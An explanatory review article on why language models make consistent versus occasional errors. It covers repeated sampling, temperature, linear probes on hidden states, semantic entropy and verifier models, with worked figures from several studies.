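# When language models encode the right answer but give a wrong one: consistent errors, occasional errors and what internal states reveal

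## How a model's answers are sampled and its internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Most systems choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model, which has about 7 billion parameters and internal computations that anyone can inspect, answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once.

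Orgad and colleagues also ran a small classifier over the numbers the network computed while producing each response. Of the 30 responses, the classifier gave its highest score to the one that named Blaenavon, even though the answers alone suggest that the model has the fact wrong. They list this case among five such successes, so it illustrates the phenomenon but doesn't show how common it is. Studying such cases requires knowing how a network arrives at an answer and what tools exist for reading the numbers it computes on the way.

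### How a network produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an adjustment to the vector and can draw on information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two models of the size used in much of this research, have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token answer produces 320 hidden states.

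After the last layer comes the readout. The network multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, and the result is a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities, and lower values shift probability towards the most probable token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each question gets one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text until the response ends. Repeated sampling does this multiple times, starting from the same question each time.

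The two procedures can give quite different pictures of one model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a question has three possible answers, each a single token long:

| Answer | Probability at T = 1 | Greedy decoding, 30 runs | Expected in 30 samples, T = 1 | Expected in 30 samples, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (wrong) | 0.50 | 30 | 15 | about 20 |
| Y (correct) | 0.30 | 0 | 9 | about 7 |
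| Z (wrong) | 0.20 | 0 | 6 | about 3 |

A test that uses only greedy answers marks this model wrong, even though sampling at T = 1 produces the right answer almost a third of the time.

The Welsh question is a far more lopsided case, though an answer that appears once in 30 samples could have an underlying probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Small samples can also miss rare answers entirely. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 samples, and is practically certain to appear in 1,000. Orgad and colleagues chose 30 because the share of questions with at least one correct answer levelled off around there. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 samples per question.

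Most answers are several tokens long, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. Gekhman and colleagues point out that greedy decoding can miss a more likely answer because it picks the most probable token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.4, while another first token has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.24, although the other answer has a probability of 0.36. The phrase "the model's most likely answer" is therefore ambiguous unless one says how the answer was obtained.

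### Training and testing a linear probe

The classifier that picked out Blaenavon is a linear probe. To build one, Orgad and colleagues first had the model answer a set of training questions (10,000 for the larger datasets) by greedy decoding, and marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. They left out refusals. From each response they took the hidden state h at one chosen token and layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then fitted one weight for each number in h, plus a constant b:

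estimated probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training changes only w and b, not the language model itself. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the best layer, then tested the finished probe on separate questions. The separate test is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental features of its training examples.

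The choice of token matters too, because models rarely answer in one word. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call such tokens the exact answer tokens, and the probe in the Welsh case read the last of them. To choose among 30 responses, they scored each one and kept the highest. A probe that does well at this shows that correctness is decodable, meaning that a specified method can recover it from the hidden states, but does not show whether the model uses that information.

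Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the probe scores the correct one higher in five (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

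AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUC and still produce very inaccurate probabilities. The choice of answers to pair also matters. If they come from many different questions, a probe can get a high AUC just by telling easy questions from hard ones, which would not help in choosing between two answers to the same question, such as Caerleon and Blaenavon.

### The logit lens, P(True) and semantic entropy

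The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer, multiplies it by the matrix meant for the last layer, and shows which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, where GPT-2's guesses mostly went from rough to good well before the final layer. However, the lens can be misleading at early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it was biased towards some tokens over others until the very end of the network.

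P(True) needs no access to hidden states. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True".

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those that imply one another, and computed the entropy (a measure of spread) over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group, so a change of wording does not count as uncertainty. For the 30 Welsh answers, a simple version that counts the answers in each group gives about 0.15, while 30 answers with different meanings would give 3.4. The method would therefore not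 flag Caerleon, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is unsuited to consistent errors.

### Early evidence that models carry information about correctness

Three works from 2022 and 2023 developed the idea that a network might contain usable information about whether its own answers are right. All three report early results on models that newer ones have long since replaced.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own models, which had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the models judged their own answers poorly, and P(True) was typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples, the probabilities became much more reliable. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then right substantially more often than answers in general, and the margin grew with model size.

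The same researchers also trained models to predict, before giving any answer, whether they would get a question right. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at T = 1. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. On unseen questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUC of 0.864. Training on trivia alone carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

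Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network along with the new output, so these figures are not strictly probe results. They show what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than could be read from it before fine-tuning. The researchers also acknowledge that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is for anyone. As a partial check, they compared two models trained on different data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

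Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, left the network alone and did without labels as well. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". It records the hidden state for each version and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states, so that the probe cannot simply read off which word came last. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

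[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. Setting both to 0.5 would also make it small, so the second term rules that out by rewarding confident values. The formula doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

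Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, a modest gain of four points over the 67.2% for the models' own outputs after correcting for bias towards one answer. The average excludes a sixth model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

In the more telling experiment, researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the model. This had little effect on most of the models, but the output accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So in this one model, the outputs got worse without any loss of the information in the hidden states. It is less certain what the probe had found, since *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method may pick up some other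 prominent feature of the text.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, again used labelled data but with a harder test. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a wrong detail ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained their classifier, a small neural network instead of a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the statements, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%, barely better than chance.

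Despite the paper's title, most of these statements were given to the model rather than generated by it. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, accuracy at the best layer was 64%. It rose to 71% after the researchers used some of those statements to adjust the cut-off between true and false.

Azaria and Mitchell also asked why a model would generate a falsehood that can be detected from its hidden states, and offered three reasons. First, a model commits to each token as it writes. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 in March 2023 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, a correct answer may have many phrasings that split its probability, so a single wrong phrasing can be more likely than any of them. Third, random sampling sometimes picks a bad token. This can explain an occasional error, but it hardly explains why a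 model would answer "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30.

*LUMOS* (2026) adapts their classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring each of four options from its hidden state and choosing the highest. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which ran the classifier on altered versions of its test statements, argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

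## Sorting errors by what happens when a question is asked again

Asking each question once does not distinguish an occasional slip from an error the model would make 29 times out of 30. In the October 2024 paper that contains the Welsh example, Orgad and colleagues proposed sorting errors by repeating each question, which requires no access to hidden states. They asked the model each question 30 times in the same words at T = 1, and counted the different answers, the correct answers, and the occurrences of the most common wrong answer. They used these counts and the number of refusals to assign each question to one or more of five types.

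| Type | Rule for 30 samples | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses to answer | The model declines at least 15 times | None |
| B: consistently correct | The correct answer appears at least 15 times | B1: always correct; B2: sometimes wrong |
| C: consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least 15 times | C1: the correct answer never appears; C2: it appears at least once |
| D: two competing answers | The correct answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less | None |
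| E: many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | E1: the correct answer never appears; E2: it appears at least once |

A type applies to a question as put to a particular model, not to a single response. Type B is included in the list of errors because it is where occasional errors occur. If a model gets a question right 25 times and wrong 5 times, the question is B2, and each of the 5 wrong responses is an occasional error.

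The types cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA. A question fits none of them if, for example, the correct answer appears 4 times, one wrong answer appears 12 times, and eight other wrong answers share the remaining 14 samples. The correct answer is then too rare for type D, the most common wrong answer is too rare for type C, and there are only ten different answers, one fewer than type E requires.

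Other questions fit several types at once, as Orgad and colleagues intended. In their example, one wrong answer appears in 15 samples and the other 15 contain more than ten different answers, so the question is both type C and type E. This overlap isn't a problem for their later experiments, because they train a separate probe for each type to distinguish it from the others.

### Classifying real examples

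The Welsh question is type C because Caerleon appears 29 times, well above the 15-sample threshold, and the single correct answer, Blaenavon, makes it C2. It cannot also be type D, which requires at least five correct responses.

When asked repeatedly for the only letter that appears in no US state's name, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Q, which is correct, 15 times and X, which appears in Texas, 15 times. Orgad and colleagues present this as an example of two competing answers. But 15 is "at least half", so the question also meets their thresholds for both consistently correct (B2) and consistently incorrect (C2).

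Whenever a model gives only two answers to a question, one of them must appear at least 15 times, so type D never applies alone. Orgad and colleagues also used the taxonomy on Winobias, where the model decides which of two professions a pronoun refers to. A model that chose by tossing a coin would be "consistently" correct or incorrect on every question, and about 64% of the questions would also count as type D. On tasks like this, "consistently" means little unless the counts are well above 15.

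The example question for type E is who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*. The model named 22 different people. Frederick Forsyth, the correct answer, appeared once, and the most common wrong answer, Barry Lancet, appeared four times. Three responses contained no answer. (The published counts add up to 29, not 30.) The question is classed as E2 because the model gave more than ten different answers and one of them was correct.

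A maths problem with a very different pattern of answers has the same label. It asks how many years from now it will be five years before the 200th anniversary of a skyscraper built 100 years ago. Mistral-7b-instruct gave the correct answer, 95, in 14 of 30 samples, and spread the other 16 over 14 wrong answers, none of which appeared more than twice. One more correct response would have made the question B2 as well. A majority vote over the samples gets the skyscraper problem right but wrongly names Barry Lancet as the author of *The Kill List*.

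### What the patterns leave undecided

Orgad and colleagues use these patterns to infer what the model has retained. When its answers are mostly right, they say, the model has the correct information and sampling sometimes leads to a mistake. When its answers are mostly wrong but occasionally right, it seems to have some knowledge of the correct answer. Many different answers suggest the model has low confidence in all of them.

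The interpretation of B2 is the safest, because a model is unlikely to give the right name in most of 30 samples by accident. The evidence for C2 is much weaker. The single Blaenavon answer might reflect a learned link between that town and UNESCO, or the model might just be naming towns in southeast Wales, of which there are not many. The Frederick Forsyth answer might also be chance, because the other 21 names include real thriller writers such as David Baldacci and Eric Lustbader, and a model picking thriller writers at random would sometimes pick Forsyth. The interpretation of C1 is even less certain, because the model may have learned nothing about the correct answer or may give it a probability too low to show up in 30 samples.

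The counts also don't show where a consistent error comes from. The Caerleon error may come from a false fact that the model memorised in training. The same model also split 29 to 1 on a word problem in which Joy has 30 pencils, Colleen has 50, and each pencil costs $4. Colleen paid $80 more than Joy, but the model answered $16 in 29 of its 30 samples. It is unlikely to have memorised a false fact about Joy and Colleen, and a better guess is that its calculation went wrong in the same way each time.

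*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) documents more errors of this kind by varying the numbers in school maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct repeatedly applied an unjustified unit conversion when one problem specified a single cup of water. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Failures clustered around particular inputs in most of the model and problem pairs examined, so repeated errors are not confined to trivia or to one 7-billion-parameter model.

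### How much depends on chance

The line between C1 and C2 depends on whether at least one response out of 30 is correct. If each response has a probability p of being correct, the chance that n independent samples contain no correct answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an answer with a true probability of 1/30,

(29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

If Blaenavon's true probability were exactly 1/30, rerunning the experiment with the same model would label the question C1 about 36% of the time. The model would answer Blaenavon once in about 37% of reruns and two or more times in about 26%.

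It takes 89 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once. If 30 samples contain no correct answer, the true probability of a correct one could still be as high as about 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so "never correct" means something closer to "probably correct less than one time in ten".

This noise may appear in the published results. With greedy decoding, Mistral-7b-instruct correctly answered 5% of the questions in the maths dataset that Orgad and colleagues had classed as C1. Chance or an occasional grading mistake could explain this.

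The 15-sample threshold is noisy too. A wrong answer with a true probability of 0.4 will appear at least 15 times in about 18% of runs, while one with a probability of 0.6 will appear fewer than 15 times in about 10%. Some published C2 cases are close to the threshold. When asked which property on the British Monopoly board lies south of the Thames, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Coventry Street 17 times and Old Kent Road, the correct answer, 3 times. This question has the same label as the Welsh one, but could easily lose that label in a second run.

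Averages over thousands of questions are steadier than single labels, but any large group of C1 questions will still include some that the model would have answered correctly at least once on another run.

### Stricter definitions

A self-consistent error, a category introduced in 2025, must meet a much stricter standard. Greedy decoding must produce the wrong answer, and all 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 must agree with that answer in meaning. If even one sample differs in meaning, the error is classed as inconsistent.

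Starting from the greedy answer changes which questions can count as errors. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the greedy answer was wrong on 12% of the B2 questions, which the model usually gets right when sampled, so that 12% can count as greedy errors. The greedy answer was correct on 11% of the C2 questions, which the model usually gets wrong when sampled, and that 11% cannot count as self-consistent errors, no matter how often the wrong answer appears.

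*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) distinguishes "stubborn" errors from "transient" ones. It describes a stubborn error as a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence and repeats across random samples. It attributes transient errors, in which the model's answers vary from sample to sample, to a lack of relevant knowledge.

Their formal definition of a stubborn error uses a different test, however. It takes the question's input vectors x, adds a small random change ε, and compares the model's output probabilities before and after. The error is stubborn if

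average over ε of D(P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x + ε)) ≤ δ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and δ is a small threshold. The formula requires the probabilities to stay stable but doesn't require them to favour one answer. A model that stayed evenly split between two wrong answers after every small change would satisfy it, even though repeated sampling would produce both answers.

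Liew and colleagues use a third criterion in their experiments. They drew five responses per question at T = 1 and kept the questions with "high semantic consistency", a term they don't quantify. To examine 50 stubborn errors and 50 correct answers more closely, they also required an output probability above 80%. Their proposed detector gives each answer a single score and doesn't label it stubborn or transient.

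### Why the rates cannot be compared

A calculation shows how far these definitions can diverge. It assumes that a question has one wrong answer and one correct answer, each a single token long, and that the samples are independent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then squares the odds, so a wrong answer four times as likely as the correct one becomes sixteen times as likely. The last column of the table treats "high semantic consistency" as agreement among all five samples, which is one possible reading.

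| Probability of the wrong answer at T = 1 | Chance of "consistently incorrect" (at least 15 of 30, T = 1) | Chance of "self-consistent" (15 of 15, T = 0.5) | Chance that 5 of 5 are wrong (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.80 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.90 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 59% |
| 29/30 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

If every question put to a model looked like the third row, one researcher would report that practically all its errors are consistent and another would report 40%, even though they agree about the model itself. No fixed conversion factor can reconcile the definitions, because the last two columns change order between the second and third rows. The definitions mostly agree only in extreme cases such as Caerleon.

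The reported percentages may also be shares of different totals. Liew and colleagues' filtered set includes questions that the model consistently gets right, because they aim to distinguish these from stubborn errors. The size of that set therefore doesn't show what share of errors are stubborn.

Some studies classify errors by changing the prompt instead of resampling answers to the same one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls an error persistent if the model repeats it whatever prompt it receives. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for an error that recurs under every equivalent phrasing, and "semantic illusion" for one that some other phrasing corrects. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Readers therefore need to know which definition a study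 uses to interpret its rate of "confabulations".

Studies differ just as much in what they count as good performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test of 18 models in which most errors involve misreading images, requires 16 successes in a row on a family of prompts. A model with a 95% chance of success on each try would manage this only 44% of the time, yet it would be consistently correct under the rule of Orgad and colleagues. The test also records why runs failed, which a failure rate alone does not show. Of 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers and 3% were refusals.

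### Temperature and the judging of answers

Changing the temperature can move a question from one type to another. In the simplified two-answer model above, an answer with a probability of 1/30 at T = 1 has a probability of 1/842 at T = 0.5. The chance that it appears at least once in 30 samples drops from 64% to about 3.5%, so a question that was probably C2 becomes almost certainly C1. The calculation is only approximate for answers several tokens long, because the temperature acts on each token separately. Orgad and colleagues report that lower temperatures generally gave less truthful answers across repeated trials, though they don't give figures.

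All these counts also depend on which answers a person or program treats as the same. Orgad and colleagues generally count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer before any alternative. TriviaQA lists accepted variants of each answer, which makes matching easier. If no reference answer matches, they use Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the short answer from the response, with up to five attempts. They checked the grading rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases, except on one dataset where it rejected correct answers. For that dataset, they used a language model as the judge.

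Even a low rate of grading errors can misclassify many questions when a single response can change the category. If a grader wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one "correct" response in 26% of questions where all 30 were wrong, and so move those questions from C1 to C2. A judge that failed to recognise 2% of equivalent answers would wrongly exclude about 26% of self-consistent errors, because their answers would no longer appear to meet the required level of agreement.

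Wording also affects how wrong answers are counted. If a model answers "Caerleon" nine times and "the town of Caerleon" seven times, an exact text comparison counts two wrong answers, neither of which reaches 15, while a person would count one that appears 16 times. Numbers are easier to compare, but an exact comparison still treats a near miss as a separate answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 40% of the failed combinations of prompt and model were off by one or had a single wrong element. A question might therefore count as "many answers" because of small slips around the correct value.

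Liew and colleagues graded the same benchmark in two ways, by similarity in meaning to the reference answer and by word overlap with it. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.48 with the first method and 0.75 with the second. Changing only the grader made the same detector look either no better than chance or fairly good.

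## Why consistent errors persist and escape detection

Semantic entropy and majority voting assume that a model without the right answer will give different answers on different tries, so agreement is a sign of truth. The assumption holds for *The Kill List*, where Mistral-7b-instruct named 22 different people, but fails for Caerleon. Repeated sampling measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and they can be just as concentrated on a false answer as on a true one.

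### A wrong answer with zero entropy

Suppose the model had answered the Welsh question ten times and named Caerleon every time. The ten answers form a single group with a share of 1, so

entropy = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten answers of "Paris" to a question about the capital of France would also give 0. No cut-off can separate the two cases, and drawing more samples doesn't help unless one of them gives a different answer.

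The detector, which treats high entropy as a sign of error, can even do worse than guessing. Suppose every error in a test set has an entropy of 0, while 8% of the correct answers belong to questions where the samples vary a little. In 92% of the pairs of an error and a correct answer, both have an entropy of 0, and a tie counts as half a success. In the other 8%, the correct answer has the higher entropy, so the detector ranks the pair wrongly. The AUC is therefore 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46.

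*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure for semantic entropy on one model's consistent errors, though real data are unlikely to be this tidy.

### Matched tests on four models

Tan and colleagues introduced a strict category, self-consistent errors, in which the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples agree with it. To measure how much harder these errors are to detect, they built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. The sets matched in their numbers of errors and correct answers, so a trained probe had equally many examples to learn from in each.

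They compared four kinds of detector: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), semantic entropy over ten samples, and a probe. The probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden state of the answer's final token. The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
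|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, follow the same pattern. Across all four, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores for probes trained and tested on the same dataset dropped much less. On SciQ, for example, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.89 on inconsistent errors and 0.83 on self-consistent ones.

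Tan and colleagues take the drop in the probe's score as a sign that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to catch consistent errors. That seems a little strong, since 0.79 is still well above chance. However, each probe was trained on a set whose errors were all self-consistent, which a detector in ordinary use would rarely have. Part of the score may also come from telling hard questions from easy ones.

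### Reading a second model

If consistent errors are peculiar to one model, another model might expose them. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, which doesn't write anything itself. They train a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states and combine the two error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

Here s_M comes from the model that wrote the answer and s_V from the verifier. The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on validation data. Qwen2.5-14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama-3.1-70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B.

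For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.08 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier raised the score to 0.87, but the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's hidden states contributed nothing. This improvement reflects what the larger model can recognise and is not evidence that the smaller one encodes the right answer.

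A probe on Llama-3.2-3B alone reached an AUC of 0.81, nearly as good as a probe on the model that wrote the answers, which is more than twice as large. Both probes may be detecting something general, such as how obscure the question is, instead of knowledge particular to one model.

The idea of using a verifier came from the finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large and presumably gets many of those questions right, so the low overlap doesn't show that the two models fail independently.

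*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models get wrong. With three wrong options per question, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models often chose the same wrong option, and that accurate models did so more often. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed.

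Newer work also questions how much a different model family adds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. If the two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

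p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The measured results are similar. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This doesn't contradict the 9.6% figure, because judging a ready-made claim is different from answering an open question, where models can be wrong in many ways. But these results do suggest choosing a verifier mainly for its accuracy. The results of Tan and colleagues also suggest this, because the two largest verifiers scored almost equally well alone (0.874 and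 0.869) although only one came from a different family.

### Larger models

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

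The number of consistent errors can stay the same as models get larger even if the questions they get wrong change. A larger model may learn the answer to one question but repeatedly give the same wrong answer to another, on which a smaller model's answers varied. These two changes would cancel out in the total.

Faulty benchmarks could also keep the count of self-consistent errors high. If the reference answer is wrong, a better model will give the true answer every time and the grader will record a self-consistent error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, though, and most of the questions that all 37 models missed had a sound reference answer. Tan and colleagues found that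 their automatic grader disagreed with a human on only 1 of 300 answers, but that check would miss faulty reference answers if the human relied on them too.

Consistent errors are also common in commercial models on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 samples, 50 per question, on competition maths and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. Agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 exceeded 0.8 on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the same overconfidence.

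The 48% figure calls for some caution because students on a graduate course ran the models separately and didn't record the exact versions. Agreement is also more likely with only four options than on an open question such as the Welsh one.

### Reasoning makes errors fewer but more alike

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing any weights.

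Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems at a temperature of 0.6. The main measure, the collision index, is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are identical. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, if four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six were 12, it would be 1.

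The table shows the change when reasoning is turned on. A problem counts as "mostly wrong" if fewer than half of the usable answers are correct. The first three benchmarks are open-ended maths, and the last two are multiple choice.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
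| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, but the problems that a model still gets wrong with reasoning on are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where each mode produced at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems, by a median of 0.12. Six of the nine results are compatible with no change, so the evidence is mainly that all nine moved in the same direction.

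Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, reducing the average share of mostly wrong problems from 37% to 14%. Althoubi doesn't establish whether the number of completely consistent errors rises or falls. The paper's title also overstates how badly agreement performs. For Qwen3-32B, the share of agreeing samples still predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.94 on MATH-500 with reasoning (0.96 without) and 0.83 on the other four benchmarks (0.89 without). Agreement can predict correctness well across a whole benchmark and still miss nearly all the self-consistent errors in it.

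Giving more weight to confident answers didn't fix the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a simple majority vote after correction for the number of tests. In the 8B model, a high probability for the answer tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

A model asked to check its own work may apply a concept differently when judging than when writing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested for this in ten commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then have to answer its own version. This kind of consistency is different from agreement among repeated samples.

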